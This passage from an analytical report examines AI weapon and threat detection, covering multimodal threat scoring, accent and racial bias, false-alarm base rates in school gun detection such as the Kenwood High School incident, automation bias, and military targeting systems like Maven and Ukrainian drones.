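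Some gesture systems depend even more on cooperation. *EgoNRG* (2026) is a dataset of 3,000 videos of people in protective equipment signalling to robots, intended for cameras worn on the signaller's head. Like Hecker's accelerometers, these cameras work only with people who agree to wear them.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the system at the gate has labelled the object "rifle" with a confidence of 0.82 and the shout "order to fire" with a confidence of 0.64. If these numbers were true probabilities and the two models made mistakes independently, the chance that both labels are right would be 0.82 × 0.64, or 0.52. The chance that at least one is right would be 0.94. The average of the two scores is 0.73. If the alert threshold is 0.7, the system raises no alert if it multiplies the scores, but it raises one under either of the other rules, so a threat score is hard to interpret without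 knowing which rule produced it.

Combining video and audio helps most when the camera and the microphone fail for different reasons. For example, a van door may hide a rifle without muffling a shout. But a war film on a television can cause false detections in both models at once, because the gun and the order appear together. Sound also reaches the microphone later than light reaches the camera. It travels at about 343 metres a second, so a shout from 100 metres away arrives almost 0.3 seconds after the camera has recorded the speaker's mouth opening. The software has to correct for the distance or accept a less exact match in timing.

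A fusion model can learn its own rule for combining sound and pictures if its training examples are varied enough. *TinyM2Net*, a system for very small devices, classified helicopters, bombs, guns and tanks from pictures and sound, but all the data came from four YouTube videos. With four classes and four videos, a model may learn to tell the videos apart by their lighting or background noise without learning much about weapons.

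### How TACTIC-GRAPHS produces a threat score

TACTIC-GRAPHS, Meng's July 2025 system for judging intent, is a more ambitious attempt at fusion. It uses a graph, which is a set of points called nodes with links between them. Each of Meng's inputs has its own node, from the weapon's grip and muzzle angle to the speaker's pitch, speech rate and accent. Further nodes describe the person's posture and how fast they move. Some links connect sound to picture, and others run forward in time, for instance from the appearance of a weapon to a command and then to an action.

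The system updates each node with information from its neighbours, by a method known as graph attention:

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ )

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers at a neighbouring node j, and W is a table of weights that the model learns in training. The function σ bends the result, so that the network can represent more than straight-line relationships. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how much neighbour j counts. To find it, the model calculates a raw score e for each neighbour and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

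eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The sign ‖ joins two lists end to end, and a is another list of learned weights. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

In an invented example, a node for the man's action has three neighbours, for grip, pitch and accent, with raw scores of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The formula turns these scores into attention weights of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. If the neighbours' values after multiplication by W are 0.8 for grip, 0.3 for pitch and 0.9 for accent, the weighted sum is 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.9, or 0.74. If the accent value were 0.1 instead, with the same grip, pitch and attention weights, the sum would be 0.48.

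After several such steps, the system outputs its threat score, intent confidence and mission type. Meng describes the links as causal and argues that the attention weights make the score explainable. The weights show which inputs most influenced the calculation, but they cannot show that the shout made the man raise his rifle, since one event can follow another without being caused by it.

### The evidence for TACTIC-GRAPHS

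Meng reports 89.3% accuracy on TACTIC-AVS, a set of simulated tactical videos. The paper describes this figure in one place as the accuracy of aligning sound and picture in time, and in another as the accuracy of recognising threatening behaviour. These are different tasks, and a system could match every shout to the correct frame but still fail to tell a dangerous scene from a harmless one.

Meng doesn't state how many videos TACTIC-AVS contains, who appears in them, who labelled them or how they were divided between training and testing. A result of 89.3% could mean 25 correct answers out of 28 or 893 out of 1,000. With 28 videos, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 73% and 96%. Meng also doesn't give the sizes of the two speech datasets, TACTIC-Voice and TACTIC-Accent-10. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, list the number of clips in every class and link to the source videos.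 Meng offers the data to academics who want to reproduce the work, subject to authorisation.

In one passage, Meng says the system has also recognised threats in "real-world combat data". The only real footage the paper describes is one 32-second clip, and the paper's details about it conflict. One account gives 800 frames at 25 frames a second, but a table of the file's properties lists 973 frames at 30 frames a second. Meng's extraction step produced 795 frames.

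The system matches words to frames by time, so it needs the correct frame rate. Frame 750 comes 30 seconds into the clip at 25 frames a second, but 25 seconds in at 30 frames a second. If part of the software used the wrong rate, it would pair that frame with words from five seconds earlier or later. Meng reports keeping delays within 150 milliseconds.

The clip would be a poor test of threat recognition even with perfect timing. It shows a rifle and an air pistol in a soft carrying case, and Meng concludes that the equipment is probably for training, not direct use in combat. The paper gives no threat score for the clip and doesn't establish what the correct score would be. Meng also generated pictures of a similar rifle from a written description to give the system details missing from the footage, so some of the evidence about the weapon did not come from the camera.

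The voice is even more doubtful. Command-like speech takes up a little over a third of the soundtrack, but Meng found signs that it may come from a recording playing in the background, perhaps in a classroom or a meeting room. If so, the speaker may never have been near the rifle. TACTIC-GRAPHS is built to find chains that run from a weapon through a command to an action, so it could have wrongly linked a bag of training equipment to speech from a loudspeaker.

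Meng proposes the system for battlefield sensing, law enforcement, border control and national surveillance. The paper does not discuss how anyone might misuse it, or what should happen to a person who receives a high score by mistake. It does advise caution about one output, the speaker's likely origin.

### When an accent raises the score

Meng's accent module estimates where a speaker comes from by turning the voice into a list of numbers and comparing it with a stored list for each region. In tests, the correct region was among its three best guesses 78.6% of the time.

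For the 32-second clip, the module ranked Bangkok as the most likely location, with a confidence of 64.2% in one section of the paper and 78.2% in the next. The speaker uses standard Mandarin, which does not rule out Bangkok because the city has a large population of Chinese descent. However, the paper contains no independent evidence of where the speaker grew up or where the clip was filmed. Meng therefore treats the result as a lead to check against other evidence.

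The design of the threat score lacks that caution. One of Meng's diagrams connects accent only to the guess about region, but accent is also a node in the graph that produces the threat score, and the paper does not report its weight. It is also unclear whether a high accent value means a close match to the regional pattern, because Meng calls the measurement a "distance" score but defines it as a similarity. The clip's value was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would put the speaker close to the pattern if it is a distance but far from it if it is a similarity. A programmer who misread the definition would raise the scores of the wrong people.

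In a war between people from different regions, accent gives some information about which side a speaker is on, but where few people are fighters, adding it to a threat score mostly adds alerts about civilians. Suppose that 1,000 people pass a checkpoint and ten of them are fighters. Eight of the ten have a northern accent, and so do 297 of the other 990. Fighters then make up 2.6% of the people with northern accents, compared with 1% of everybody, but 297 of the 305 people with that accent are not fighters. Accent is even less informative when an armed group recruits from the surrounding population, as many do in civil wars, because the fighters then sound like their neighbours.

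Removing the accent node would not fully solve the problem, because other measurements also vary with language. Meng treats variation in pitch as a sign of mood or of a commanding tone, but in Mandarin pitch distinguishes one word from another, so even a calm speaker's pitch varies. Words per minute are also hard to compare, because written Chinese has no spaces between words and the count depends on how the software divides the text. Meng reports no test for such effects, but a developer could check for them by having people with different accents record the same words, adding each recording to the same video and comparing the threat scores.

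Transcription errors can make matters worse for the same people. Wee and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of speech recognisers on air traffic radio, in which accuracy differed by up to 26% between accents. Their own results also suggest that accent affects accuracy, although they do not separate its effect from those of vocabulary and noise. The software is therefore more likely to mishear a speaker whose accent is rare in its training data. If the man at the gate calls out "Don't shoot" and the software catches only "shoot", it records his plea as an order. His accent may then raise the score again through its own node. A guard who sees only the final score of 0.74 cannot tell that the man's accent took it over the threshold.

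## How often are the alerts wrong, and do human checkers catch the errors?

When real weapons are rare, most alerts are false even with a very accurate detector. Baltimore County is a convenient example because the size of its system is public. Its schools had connected more than 7,000 cameras to Omnilert's gun detector by the time of the Kenwood alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

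### One real gun a year

Suppose that one person a year, not counting police officers, carries a real gun past one of the district's 7,000 cameras, and that each camera raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days, or almost three years. Together the cameras run for 2,555,000 camera-days a year, so the district would get 2,555 false alarms a year, or seven a day. If the detector's recall is 90%, the district could expect 0.9 true alerts in the same year.

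share of alerts that are true = r × g / (r × g + f × C × 365)

Here r is the recall, g is the number of real guns in view each year, f is the number of false alarms per camera per day, and C is the number of cameras. With these figures, the share of alerts triggered by a real gun is 0.9 / 2,555.9, or 0.035%, which is about one alert in 2,840.

The next table shows how this share changes with the confidence threshold. The false-alarm rates and recalls are invented.

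| Threshold | False alarms per camera | False alarms per year | Recall | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100 days | 25,550 | 95% | 1 in 26,900 |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 days | 2,555 | 90% | 1 in 2,840 |
| High | 1 in 10,000 days | 256 | 60% | 1 in 427 |
| Very high | 1 in 100,000 days | 26 | 30% | 1 in 86 |

The share of alerts that are true is about 300 times higher in the last row than in the first, but at the highest threshold the detector would miss the gun in seven years out of ten. For half the alerts to be true at a recall of 60%, each camera could raise only one false alarm about every 11,700 years.

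The share of alerts that are correct depends just as much on how often real guns appear. If a gun came into view every week instead of once a year, one in 56 alerts at the medium threshold would be correct. The same model could therefore be nearly useless in a school but usually right when it reports rifles at a military checkpoint.

The medium row is probably close to what Baltimore County's staff experience. The Baltimore Banner reports that they have received "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If that means 2,000 to 10,000 over two years, 7,000 cameras produced one alert per 500 to 2,600 camera-days. This estimate is rough because the district was still installing the system in the first months and the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500 cameras. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the software's flags before they reached the district,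 so the software raised about 25 flags for every alert that staff saw.

Benchmarks cannot measure false-alarm rates this low. Software that checks one frame a second examines 86,400 frames per camera per day, so one false alarm in 1,000 days means one mistake in about 86 million frames. Neighbouring frames are so alike that comparing them with separate test pictures is only approximate, but the 2,191 pictures that Dumitru and Spînu used are still far too few to measure such a rate. A buyer has to run the detector on its own cameras for weeks and count the false alarms.

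### The French trial

France did run such a trial, under a 2023 law that temporarily allowed video-analysis software at large public events, including the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. They used the software 47 times at about 70 places, with about 800 cameras, according to a Senate report by Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*. The software could look for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a crowd surge or a weapon. Staff checked its alerts and counted how many were right. The official assessment is the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025).

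Its firearm results all come from Cannes, which tested software from the company Videtics, and none come from the Games. The three organisations that worked on the Games used software from another company, Wintics, which did not offer firearm detection because it thought its product wasn't good enough. The interior ministry knew the technology was weak and did not require bidders to provide it.

The first test, during the Cannes Film Festival, went badly. Outstretched arms and nose-scratching set off firearm alerts, and the software missed some guns that police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body. Across all types of event, it raised 37,194 alarms. Staff examined 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Staff couldn't get through the other 11,555, nearly a third, so a real emergency among them could have gone unnoticed.

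Later tests, including one at the Christmas market, went better. The software detected toy pistols and the rifles of soldiers on patrol. Across all the Cannes events, officers went to check only one alert in person, and they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair stall. False alarms remained common, and bag straps and pushchairs caused some of them.

The Comité d'évaluation attributes the better results to lower cameras, more careful settings and better cooperation with the supplier. The software did not learn from experience between the tests. The city also raised the alert threshold to reduce the load on staff. That would have removed some false alarms, and may have hidden some real ones, without making the model any better at recognising guns. According to the report, it is hard to count what such a system misses. Officers' guns are an exception, because the city knows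 who is carrying them.

The report gives no precision or recall for firearms, so its results cannot go into the formula above. For abandoned objects, SNCF counted 270 alerts from the software during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. Most of the 102 correct alerts were also of little use, as 81 concerned cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant, or 8% of the total.

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. The trial ran for 29 days during the Games, but most other events lasted only two or three days, and the Olympic sites had so many extra police that officers often saw trouble before the software could help. They favoured extending the trial, as did the four users. On firearms, this seems a fair reading of the evidence. One city's experience with one product is enough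 to reject claims that such systems work reliably as soon as they are installed, but not to show how well a carefully adjusted system performs over a year.

### What sellers have claimed

In an annex to the French evaluation, *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, Lequesne (2025) warns buyers about the American market and describes Evolv, a company that promised "weapons-free zones". Evolv sells walk-through scanners, so its record is not evidence about video recognition, though its customers are often the same schools and transport systems. The scanners did well in official tests, but later tests found that they could miss knives. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company for deceptive marketing, and the resulting order of November 2024 covers ten categories of misleading claims.

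Lequesne also writes that "false negatives" reached 85% in the New York subway and slowed the flow of passengers. Missing a weapon doesn't slow anybody down, so the figure probably refers to false alarms. A buyer who reads 85% as the share of missed weapons would think the scanners almost useless for security, rather than worrying mainly about queues and needless searches.

The annex contains a closer parallel from the London Underground, which tested AI on its cameras at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. The system was meant to detect aggression, among other things, but several times a passenger set it off by raising an arm. Police visited outside opening hours to show the cameras weapons so that the software could learn to recognise them.

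### Kenwood High School

The student with the bag of crisps in the Kenwood alert of 20 October 2025 was Taki Allen, 16, who was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the software's alert and passed it on, and it reached the district at 7:04 p.m.

Two of the district's safety managers and a schools specialist from the county police cancelled the alert by 7:06. The principal, who received alerts only for information, missed the cancellation. She reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the officer called the local police station because it was after school hours.

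The first officer reached the school at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". In nineteen minutes, an uncertain label that three people had already rejected had become a report that somebody was armed. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account of what followed. They allege that at least six police cars arrived and that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four students kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer allegedly remarked, "It's the Omnilert," after they found no weapon.

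Maryland's inspector general for education published an investigation the following month. Omnilert had attributed the error to the lighting on the crisp packet and other image problems. The inspector general instead attributed it to Allen's hand, and Matthews adds that the reflective object played a part. The inspector general also found that users who enlarged the picture on a phone could miss the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The district said it had trained school leaders in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it, and nobody had received individual training. The report recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to Omnilert's app and holding training twice a year.

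The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are the company, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is one of the organisations representing the students. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that Omnilert provided its service negligently, and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. They also accuse school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", in a passage of the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026). They want damages and a court order to stop the county and its schools using such a system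 until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The district makes a similar argument about its staff, who cancelled the alert within two minutes. GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the district's superintendent also defended the system publicly. The district later retrained its administrators and accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

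These defences are reasonable for the first review, but the alert had gone to 15 people, any of whom could act on it before seeing the cancellation. Sending alerts to the reviewers first, and to everybody else only after the reviewers had confirmed them, would have prevented this mistake. It would also delay real warnings by up to two minutes, and people could die in a shooting as a result. The Lawyers' Committee suggests the less risky change of recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, so that dispatchers can check an alert's status before sending anyone.

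### Guns found and guns missed

There is little evidence of these systems finding real guns. Julian Jones, a county councillor, said that the school system and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but his statement included no details. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a detection system in one school district that identified six real firearms. This is good evidence that such systems can find guns in schools, but six detections alone don't establish how often they do, which also depends on how many guns the system missed. The downside depends on how many false alarms came with the six detections.

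In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, at Nashville's Antioch High School, which also used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot. The suit also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. According to *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting*, a highly critical Techdirt commentary, the system detected only the responding officers' weapons.

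The same commentary quotes Omnilert tracing its expertise to US defence research on "real-time target recognition and threat classification". If this is accurate, the school product is already a civilian use of military research.

At least one other alert in Baltimore County brought in the police. In 2025, staff at Parkville High School moved students after a report of a possible gun, and police found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

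### What a second look adds

Human review can make alerts for rare events usable. In the medium row of the table, a reviewer who rejects 99% of false alarms and passes 95% of true alerts would let through about 26 false alarms and 0.86 true alerts a year, so one forwarded alert in 31 would be true. A second reviewer who does equally well would reduce the false alarms to about one every four years, and about three-quarters of the remaining alerts would be true.

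The second step assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but they probably don't, because both look at the same picture. A phone that looked like a pistol to the first reviewer is more likely than average to fool the second. A second camera angle, or a call to someone who can see the student, would help more than another reviewer looking at the same frame.

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff remove 96% of the flags, and fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts require a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags requires one. At Kenwood, the first group of reviewers forwarded a false alarm and the second group stopped it. Without these reviewers, a school would have to either ignore its detector or call the police several times a day.

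But people who reject nearly every alert can become too used to rejecting them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A person checking gun alerts has more help, because the software points to a particular moment, but true alerts may be far rarer than one in a hundred. Airports keep screeners attentive by inserting images of fake weapons among the real scans. A school could plant test alerts too, which would also show how many real ones its reviewers are likely to miss.

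During live use, neither French system marked the suspicious object on the screen, and the operators disagreed about whether it should. RATP would have liked a mark, which might have helped staff understand a false alarm more quickly. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without the software's influence. A box labelled "rifle" saves time, but it may also make staff more likely to mistake an umbrella for a rifle.

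### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested it in two experiments with a total of more than 500 people. Participants controlling a simulated armed drone saw a quick series of aerial photographs, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the people in it were enemies or allies and decide whether to fire a missile.

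After participants made a decision, a robot agreed or disagreed, and they could then change their decision. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, but its opinions were random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before they heard the robot to about 50% afterwards, no better than chance. Giving the robot a physical body made no difference, and making it look more humanlike had only a modest effect.

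Participants in the experiment had to rely on a fading memory of a symbol, so they had nothing to check when the robot contradicted them and may have had good reason to listen to it. A guard checking a camera alert can replay the video, and the district's reviewers at Kenwood overruled the software in two minutes. The experiment is a better guide to what may happen when an operator has only a score, or a picture too blurred to settle the question. None of the participants was a trained drone operator making a real decision.

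*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a much larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

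If the same pattern holds among school staff, one short training session could move them from mild distrust to too much trust. That is speculative, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Practice with examples of the system's mistakes seems safer than a presentation about what it can do.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, instead examines real organisations, comparing the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The comparison links the risk of automation bias to the way each service trains its crews and divides work between them and the computer, as well as to the technology itself. Case studies can't isolate a single cause as an experiment can, but they involve professionals under real pressure. Requiring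 a human to approve each alert therefore doesn't guarantee a useful check. The check also depends on whether that person has time to look, has access to independent evidence and can reject an alert without penalty.

It is unclear whether automation bias contributed to the Kenwood mistake. The principal may have trusted the software too much or misjudged an ambiguous picture, but the missed cancellation is enough on its own to explain the call to the police. Automation bias is more plausible among Omnilert's reviewers, who had the picture and passed on the alert. However, reviewers whose job is to avoid missing a gun may also forward doubtful pictures on purpose.

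### Race and the recognition of weapons

Allen and his three friends are Black. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Baltimore Banner that he believed racial bias had played a part, and questioned whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white students. He raised two possibilities, that the software is biased and that people are biased.

Research on human bias in this task goes back to *Prejudice and Perception* (Payne, 2001). Payne briefly showed white participants a Black or white face, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. They identified guns faster after seeing a Black face. When they had to answer within half a second, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

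*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), by Correll, Park and colleagues, tested decisions to shoot using a simple video game. Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was white. Under greater time pressure, they mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Black and white players showed similar bias, which suggests that familiarity with a stereotype may be enough to cause the bias.

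In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers' reaction times showed racial bias, but that officers made better decisions than members of the public about whether to shoot. Mekawi and Bresin combined 42 studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). They found consistent bias in reaction times and a lower threshold for shooting Black targets, but weaker evidence overall for a difference in mistaken shootings of unarmed people.

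A reviewer checking a school alert has minutes rather than the half second allowed in the laboratory task, and the extra time should help. But reviewers are more likely to rely on expectation when an object is blurred, and an alert already labelled "gun" encourages them to look for one. Officers who arrive expecting an armed person face a situation much closer to the laboratory task.

The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that it does not consider race or gender and looks only at moving objects. But the lack of an explicit input for race doesn't show that the error rate is the same for everyone. A neural network works from pixels, and a dark phone may stand out less clearly against a dark hand than against a pale one. If the training pictures contain more armed Black men than unarmed ones, the model may also learn to treat skin colour as a sign that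 someone is armed. The software in the French trial had no input describing homelessness, yet it sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

In 2020, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch reported that Google's Vision AI, a general image-recognition service, had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun" but a similar device in a light-skinned hand "electronic device". In a follow-up test, someone covered the dark hand with a pinkish overlay, and the "gun" label disappeared. Google apologised and adjusted the service, but said it had found mistaken firearm labels across a range of skin tones. The test used too few pictures to show how common the problem was.

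More recent models have been tested more systematically, though not on guns. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models Using a Novel Dataset of Parallel Images*, generated sets of nearly identical scenes in which only the person's apparent race or gender changed. The models' answers differed significantly between versions. This is a reason to test weapon detectors in the same way, but it doesn't show how they would perform.

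Such a test would be fairly cheap. A developer could film people with different skin tones holding the same phones and tools, in the same positions and light, and compare how often the detector reports a gun. Baltimore County could also use the thousands of alerts it has already received, as long as it compared the people in them with those who normally pass the same cameras. Answering Davis's question about the principal would require a separate test, in which researchers show school leaders alerts that are identical except for the student's race and record which ones the leaders report to the police.

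## Who uses these models to direct force, and who could misuse them?

Armies are the best-documented users of recognition models for directing force. Officials often publicise how many targets AI has helped them strike, but rarely how often the software mislabels something. Many other details come from unnamed sources.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes Maven's core function as object detection. The software found and labelled vehicles and equipment, so analysts had much less footage to search by hand. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023.

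Maven's vision models now feed Maven Smart System, a larger program that the company Palantir developed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box round each potential target. A person can check the label, compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the software matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

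In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered staff to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which gives it a stable place in the budget (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). That September, a Pentagon official said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its units in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

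The figure of 13,000 covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how many of those targets a vision model found. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. People choose fixed sites such as military bases long in advance, using satellite pictures and other intelligence.

Officials have revealed little about the models' accuracy. DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those tests took place in 2024 or earlier, and the models have probably improved since. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures.

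Better object labels would still not establish who is a fighter. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, told Defense One that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of evidence and that his analysts always look for corroboration (*AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, 2025).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Critics quickly blamed AI.

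Albergotti's sources instead blamed the people who had compiled the target list and failed to notice a school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. US officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

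These people all spoke anonymously, and some may have an interest in defending the software. If they are right, recognition models did not cause the error and might have prevented it. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and software that compares old and new images could have flagged these changes. As at Kenwood, people acted on information that others already had reason to doubt, but the results here were far worse.

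### Target recognition on drones in Ukraine

In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision to strike targets. Developers can train models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames, including images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. The ministry's software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in its video streams. That figure doesn't cover people, and the ministry gives no figure for false alarms.

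CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that drones in combat could recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average. Fog, decoys such as inflatable tanks, and dense towns made recognition less reliable. One company's model has separate labels for infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks. Labelling a person "infantry" assumes much more than labelling a vehicle "tank", because a visible rifle does not prove that the person belongs to an army.

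The CSIS study concluded that no drone in the war was yet fully autonomous and that people still decided whether to attack. By September 2026, this was less clear. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving into a target. Janes describes it as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

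The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision about which targets to attack. Both accounts could be true if a person approves each target and the software then keeps the drone on course. If operators only assign an area and the software chooses among the vehicles there, the Hornet would be an autonomous weapon system as this report uses the term. It is unclear from the published accounts which arrangement is more common.

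Russia has developed similar drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U drone in October 2025 and that the V2U identifies and selects its own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes another Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it strikes autonomously after an operator has chosen the target. Russia and Ukraine both had difficulties with such systems in 2025.

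In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). DW reports that the collection holds more than two million hours of footage. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes clips of a soldier jumping or a driver swerving to avoid a drone. A model trained on such clips could learn how people move when trying to escape, which it could not learn from a few hundred staged clips of people carrying guns. Partners train their models on a platform that the ministry controls and have no direct access to classified information.

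### Listening to radio and telephone calls

Russian soldiers often spoke on unprotected radio channels early in the invasion of Ukraine. WIRED's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* (2022) describes intercepted messages in which soldiers warned of artillery fire and demanded each other's positions. Software from the US company Primer transcribed, translated and analysed the messages. WIRED could not establish whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the same messages, so the story shows what the software could do but not whether anyone used its output in an attack.

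The evidence for Griselda, a Ukrainian system, is stronger. According to CSIS, it transcribes intercepted Russian audio, picks out names and other important details, and sends the results to the army's digital map. Drone operators can then send a drone to the mapped location to check. Griselda's founder estimates that it reduces human labour by 99%, but this is the seller's own figure and doesn't measure the accuracy of the transcripts.

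Even an accurate transcript may need a person to interpret it. The Star's *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024) describes how Ukrainian listeners have had to work out what Russian soldiers meant by words like these. Intercepts can support both defence and attack. They can warn a brigade to prepare for an assault, but Ukrainian soldiers also value news of Russian troop rotations because attacking then can kill the most people.

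The best-documented use of sound in Ukraine is Zvook, a network of microphones that detects approaching drones and missiles rather than speech, and usually reports them within 12 seconds. CSIS gives its false-positive rate as 1.6% but does not specify whether this is a share of alerts or of all the sounds it checks. If it is a share of all sounds, most alerts could still be false, because the microphones record far more cars and birds than missiles.

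### The Israeli audio tool

In October 2023, Israeli intelligence was searching for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. Officers listened to his calls and used an AI audio tool to estimate where he was calling from, according to *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025) in The New York Times. The article's account of the tool came from anonymous Israeli and American officials. Israel bombed the area on 31 October and killed him. The monitoring group Airwars found that the attack also killed more than 125 civilians.

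Israel had announced the strike and Biari's death at the time. It did not confirm using the audio tool. A military spokeswoman declined to discuss specific technologies but told the newspaper that Israel used such tools lawfully and responsibly and that the military was still investigating the strike.

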